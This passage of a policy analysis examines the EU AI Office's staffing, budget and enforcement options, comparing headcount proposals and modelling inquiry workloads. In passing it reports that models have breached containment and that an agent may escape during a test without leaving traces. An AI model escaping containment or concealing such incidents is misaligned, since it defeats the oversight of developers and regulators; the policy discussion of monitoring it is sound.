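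Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the centre-right EPP group, also complained about the enforcement of the Act. In September, the New York Times reported on the limits of the AI Office's staff and budget. The Commission had in effect conceded that the office needed more staff when it asked for the 38 new posts.

In public, Virkkunen mostly defended the law. On 9 October she said the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) and Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*. Five days later, in Dublin, she said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). She was responding to the criticism that the Act is too weak or the Commission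 too timid, but her statements do not address the criticism that the Office has too few people to use the powers it already has.

In November, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made a more specific demand in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the EU must be able to verify what companies declare about themselves, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on those declarations. The Future Society is not a neutral party, since Nicolas Moës, the Scientific Panel's vice-chair, has led it.

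The Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to list every case in which a model breached containment, and it needs a way to verify their answers. If either company left out an embarrassing case, the Office could discover the omission only by examining the company's records, interviewing its staff or hearing from an insider. The Commission opened a confidential reporting tool for whistleblowers when enforcement began, as McNeil reported. The tool costs little to run, but it depends on someone at the company coming forward, and the Office still needs a specialist who can tell whether a tip is right.

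According to Uuk, Virkkunen told the Financial Times in November that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to recur. If the Commission opens its two investigations this winter, the safety unit will have to supply technical evidence for both while it reads any new reports, possibly months before the first of the planned recruits starts.

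## How many staff would be enough, and who would pay for them

The AI safety unit has 38 people, and the AI Office's two enforcement units together have 72. Critics have asked for at least 160 or more than 200, and the Commission has asked for 38 extra posts. These figures each cover a different group of people, so they can't be compared directly.

### Where 160, 200 and 38 come from

The figure of 160 comes from Pour Demain, one of the three organisations that wrote to EU leaders in November. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), Pour Demain found the Office's planned staff and budget too small for its enforcement work. It recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. That total would not include staff who check hiring software or encourage companies to use AI.

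Eight think tanks reportedly asked for the same number in a July 2026 open letter to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia. The letter mainly urged the Commission to make full use of its new powers. Soares quotes its argument that the credibility of the whole system depends on penalties "in appropriate circumstances".

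AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short item on a Czech website, mentions the request for 160 staff, but the accounts of the letter from Soares, CERNAI and The Next Web do not. Christoph had cited Pour Demain's recommendation two months before the letter. The think tanks may have adopted it, or the Czech website may have merged two documents. Either way, both mentions of 160 probably come from the same estimate.

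Transformer used the same number for the whole Office, including the half that mostly promotes AI, when it wrote in September 2025 that even 160 staff might be too few.

In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Axel Voss (2024) called for over 200 staff in the regulation and compliance unit and the AI safety unit by the end of 2025. By his count, only about 30 of the Office's 85 staff were working on the AI Act at the time. He argued that the Office needed experts on every systemic risk, on the market and on the law, who could keep pace with the technology. But he seems to have taken the number from plans for the Digital Services Act. Virkkunen had promised 200 people to enforce that law, and Voss wanted the same ambition for AI.

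The two units have since reached a little over a third of his target. In the autumn of 2026 he told a Politico podcast that enforcement was still "not on the level" he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

The Commission's estimate of 53 full-time equivalents includes 38 posts for the new work on AI systems that the Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office.

| Number | Who proposed it | Whom it counts | Target date |
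|---|---|---|---|
| 38 new posts | Commission, November 2025 | Staff for the new supervision of AI systems | Originally 2026, now 2027 |
| At least 160 | Pour Demain, cited by Christoph | Staff who supervise general-purpose models | 2030 |
| Over 200 | Voss, December 2024 | Everyone in the two enforcement units | End of 2025 |

The Commission and Pour Demain could therefore both be right. If the work on models takes 160 people and the work on systems takes 53, the Office needs about 213, minus the lawyers and managers who could work on both. That is close to what Voss wanted, but his figure could not include the extra work from the Omnibus, which had not yet been proposed.

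Even the largest of these requests is small relative to the EU budget. Raising the two units from 72 people to 200 would cost about €13 million a year at the Commission's average of about €101,000 per external staff member, not counting offices and the computing power needed to test models.

### The UK institute, METR and the Digital Services Act team

Critics most often compare the AI Office with the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, Transformer reported. No newer count seems to be public. Its technical staff alone outnumbered the AI Office's entire current safety unit by more than two to one. The institute also started with £100 million, against €46.5 million for the Office, according to Centre for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer.

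But the British numbers are a better guide to how many people it takes to understand advanced models than to how many it takes to regulate them, because the institute has no law to enforce. Its staff can spend months studying one kind of failure without having to turn the result into an order that would survive a court challenge. The AI Office needs more lawyers and investigators than the institute does, but fewer researchers, because it can read the institute's published work and hire contractors.

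Voss also made an uneven comparison when he wrote in 2024 that Britain had five times the EU's capacity. He compared the institute's entire staff of more than 150 with only the 30 people in Brussels who worked on the AI Act. Counting all 85 of the Office's staff would have given a ratio of less than two to one, but it would have overstated the Office's capacity, since many of them did unrelated work.

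*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, compares the Office with METR, a much smaller body that employs 30 people and works almost entirely on the risks of AI agents. The Office's safety unit has eight more people and also has to cover biological attacks, cyberattacks and manipulation. The comparison is useful because it involves one narrow subject. But it leaves out that the Commission has hired METR, so some of those 30 people already work for the EU part of the time.

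The Commission's own team for the Digital Services Act is a closer comparison. Its staff work under the same rules on pay and hiring, read companies' risk assessments and build cases that can end in fines. It is unclear whether the team ever reached the 200 people Virkkunen promised.

That team began with advantages the AI Office lacks. Christoph notes that its staff had years of experience in enforcing EU competition law. The team can also see much of what it regulates, since anyone can open a platform and look for illegal posts. An AI agent that escapes during a test inside a company may leave no trace that outsiders can find. An AI inquiry therefore probably takes more specialist time than a platform inquiry, so 200 is not a reliable upper limit.

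The larger team did not produce quick results either. The Commission opened its first platform cases within months of the rules taking effect, but none led to a fine in the first year, according to Christoph. More staff can help the AI Office start inquiries sooner, but may do little to shorten the final legal stages.

### How many inquiries 38 people could carry

The Commission has not published how many incident reports it receives about models or how long each takes. The numbers in this illustration are therefore the author's assumptions:

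- Developers send 40 reports a year.
- Reading one report, questioning the company and checking its later updates takes one person half a month.
- One report in five needs a full inquiry, in which staff examine logs and test the model.
- A full inquiry takes four people six months.
- Each employee has ten working months a year after holidays, illness and training.
- The safety unit can spend a quarter of its time on incidents.

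The six months are not generous, since the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers more than four months after the break-ins became public. The unit also has plenty of other work. The European Commission describes regular technical meetings with developers about how they assess and reduce risks, and since August 2026 the Office has had to read the replies to its formal information requests.

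On these assumptions, the unit's 38 people supply 380 months of work a year and can spend 95 of them on incidents. Routine reading takes 20, which leaves 75 for inquiries. Each inquiry takes 24 months of work, so the unit can finish three a year, but the 40 reports require eight.

The next table changes only the share of time the unit spends on incidents.

| Share of time | Months of work for incidents | Inquiries that 38 people could finish | Staff needed to finish all eight |
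|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 0 | 212 |
| 25% | 95 | 3 | 85 |
| 50% | 190 | 7 | 43 |

The same 40 reports would justify a staff of 43 or of 212, depending on how much other work those people have, which is why the public argument about headcount is hard to settle. The Commission could narrow the disagreement by publishing how its staff divide their time, as the German government did when it estimated the hours for each task at the Federal Network Agency.

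Forty reports a year may also be a large overestimate, since the public record confirms only one formal report from OpenAI. If developers sent ten a year, two inquiries and the routine reading would take 53 months of staff time, or a quarter of the present unit's working time.

Incidents tend to cluster, so a unit with enough staff for the yearly average can still have nobody free with the expertise to assess the next report. If the Commission opens investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic this winter, and each takes four people, eight members of the unit would be busy at the same time. Those eight would have to be the ones who understand cyberattacks and AI agents, and a colleague who specialises in pathogens could not easily take over their work.

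### Supervisory fees on developers

EU taxpayers now pay for the AI Office. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms and search engines pay the Commission an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The AI Act does not appear to provide for such a fee, only for recovering costs from companies that have broken the rules.

A fee could easily raise enough money. Christoph calculates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion. Reaching Voss's figure of 200 staff would cost €13 million a year, which is less than €5 for every €100,000 of Alphabet's turnover.

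An objection to charging a fee is that the Office is short of specialists more than of money. Governments could find €13 million quickly if they wanted to, but a fee would not increase the number of Europeans who can investigate the theft of a model's weights.

Fee funding could still make those people easier to hire. With that steady income, the Office could promise posts earlier and for longer, without making them conditional on the next budget. Fee income would also grow with the number of models, whereas the Commission now has to ask for each budget increase.

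A fee on AI developers would need careful design. A cap based on profit, as in the Digital Services Act, would let a loss-making developer pay nothing, however dangerous its models. The legal form also matters. In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the fees the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. A new charge that fell mostly on American companies would also probably anger President Trump.

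OpenAI may end up in the platform system anyway. Uuk reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings it under the Digital Services Act. Any fee OpenAI pays under that Act would cover supervision of ChatGPT as a search engine, not the AI Office's work on OpenAI's models.

### A separate digital agency

In *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, Zenner and Koomen (2026) propose taking enforcement away from the Commission altogether, a plan covered in Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026). They count 171 EU digital laws and 315 EU-level bodies with some part in carrying them out. Their main objection is that the Commission negotiates trade and security with Washington while deciding cases against American companies. They write that in early 2026 von der Leyen personally delayed a fine against Google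 that the competition department had already prepared.

The proposal has three steps. The EU would first create a forum, modelled on a British one, where its digital regulators share information. From 2028, it would turn the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which manages EU funding programmes, into an enforcement agency for the largest platforms and the developers of general-purpose models. The last step, full independence across all digital law, would require changing the EU treaties.

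The second step is the one that matters for incident reports, but its legal basis is doubtful. Under the 1958 Meroni judgment, EU agencies may not exercise discretion so wide that it amounts to making policy. The 2003 regulation on executive agencies also bars those agencies from tasks that require discretion in turning political choices into action. Deciding whether to pull a popular model from the market looks like such a task. Zenner and Koomen reply that a 2014 judgment on the EU's financial markets regulator allows agencies some discretion within precise limits. They add that converting an existing agency avoids a dispute over creating a new one.

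Even if the lawyers agreed, the agency would bring few new specialists. Zenner and Koomen expect its expertise to come from the Commission's existing enforcement teams, so mostly the same people would be working for a new employer. Pooling them could help when one incident falls under several laws, and the agency might resist political pressure better. But the agency could start in 2028 at the earliest, just after the first compulsory reports about hiring and credit software. The AI Office would risk reorganising its staff while they were learning to handle those reports.

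Better coordination between existing teams would bring some of the benefit of more staff for less money. Zenner and Koomen say the AI Office and the platform teams have struggled to coordinate even on deepfakes. According to Uuk, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface recommends that the AI Office and the Digital Services Act team connect their risk assessments and rate risks on a common scheme. The two teams could start on this without a new law.

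### Special pay and borrowed staff

Ian Hogarth, who chairs the AI Security Institute, told Transformer that the institute could act like "great startups within government" because its founders had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. The Commission could ask for a similar exception for the AI Office, including a technical allowance like the British one.

An exception to EU staff rules for AI experts would be hard to limit to AI, because departments that need cybersecurity experts or chip engineers could make the same case. The Parliament and Council would also have to reopen those rules, which cover every EU institution.

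The Office could not match AI companies' pay even with an allowance as large as Britain's, but it does not need to. It needs to persuade people who already want public work to choose Brussels over London or a university, and a moderate pay rise could matter to them. Hiring them as temporary agents would achieve some of that without a new law.

Borrowing people is quicker, and the Commission already planned to take five national experts on loan. But every engineer who goes to Brussels leaves a national authority that probably has too few. Germany could spare an engineer more easily than Lithuania could. The loans are temporary, though, and an expert who spent 2027 in the safety unit would return home with more practice than any colleague, around the time the first compulsory reports arrived.

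Staff on loan from AI companies would bring the scarcest skills but also the worst conflicts of interest, since someone on leave from a developer would be poorly placed to judge that developer's account of a failure. Zenner and Koomen warn that regulators without their own technical staff already depend on outside experts, some of whom have undisclosed ties to the companies under scrutiny.

### Concentrating on the few most capable developers

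Chloé Touzet of SaferAI takes the Office's current staffing as given. She told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies developing the most capable models, and should not wait for a major incident before looking at a risk. In the illustration, the unit could still complete only three inquiries. But if four of the eight serious reports came from those companies, it could complete inquiries into three of those four priority reports.

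The Act leaves much more room for this with models than with high-risk systems. It sets no deadline for acting on a report about a model, while the seven-day limit for high-risk systems applies whoever the provider is.

In May, Christoph argued for sending information requests more widely, to every company that had signed the Code of Practice, so that the Office would find gaps before they became accepted practice. The Office went further in August and wrote to more than 30 companies. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that have not signed the Code can expect more requests than those that have. This rewards cooperation, but whether a company has signed is weak evidence of how dangerous its models are.

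The list of leading developers also changes quickly. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, and developers ranked it above the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on one coding leaderboard, The Next Web reported. If someone runs a copy of such a model on their own computers and it causes harm, Moonshot may never learn of it and so never report it. An office that watched only a few American companies could miss the case.

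Alerts from the Scientific Panel could cover part of that gap, and the Office could review its list every few months. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to shape later enforcement for years. That period ends in early February 2027, when few if any of the planned recruits will have started. For now, the Office can reassign its current staff much faster than it can hire more.
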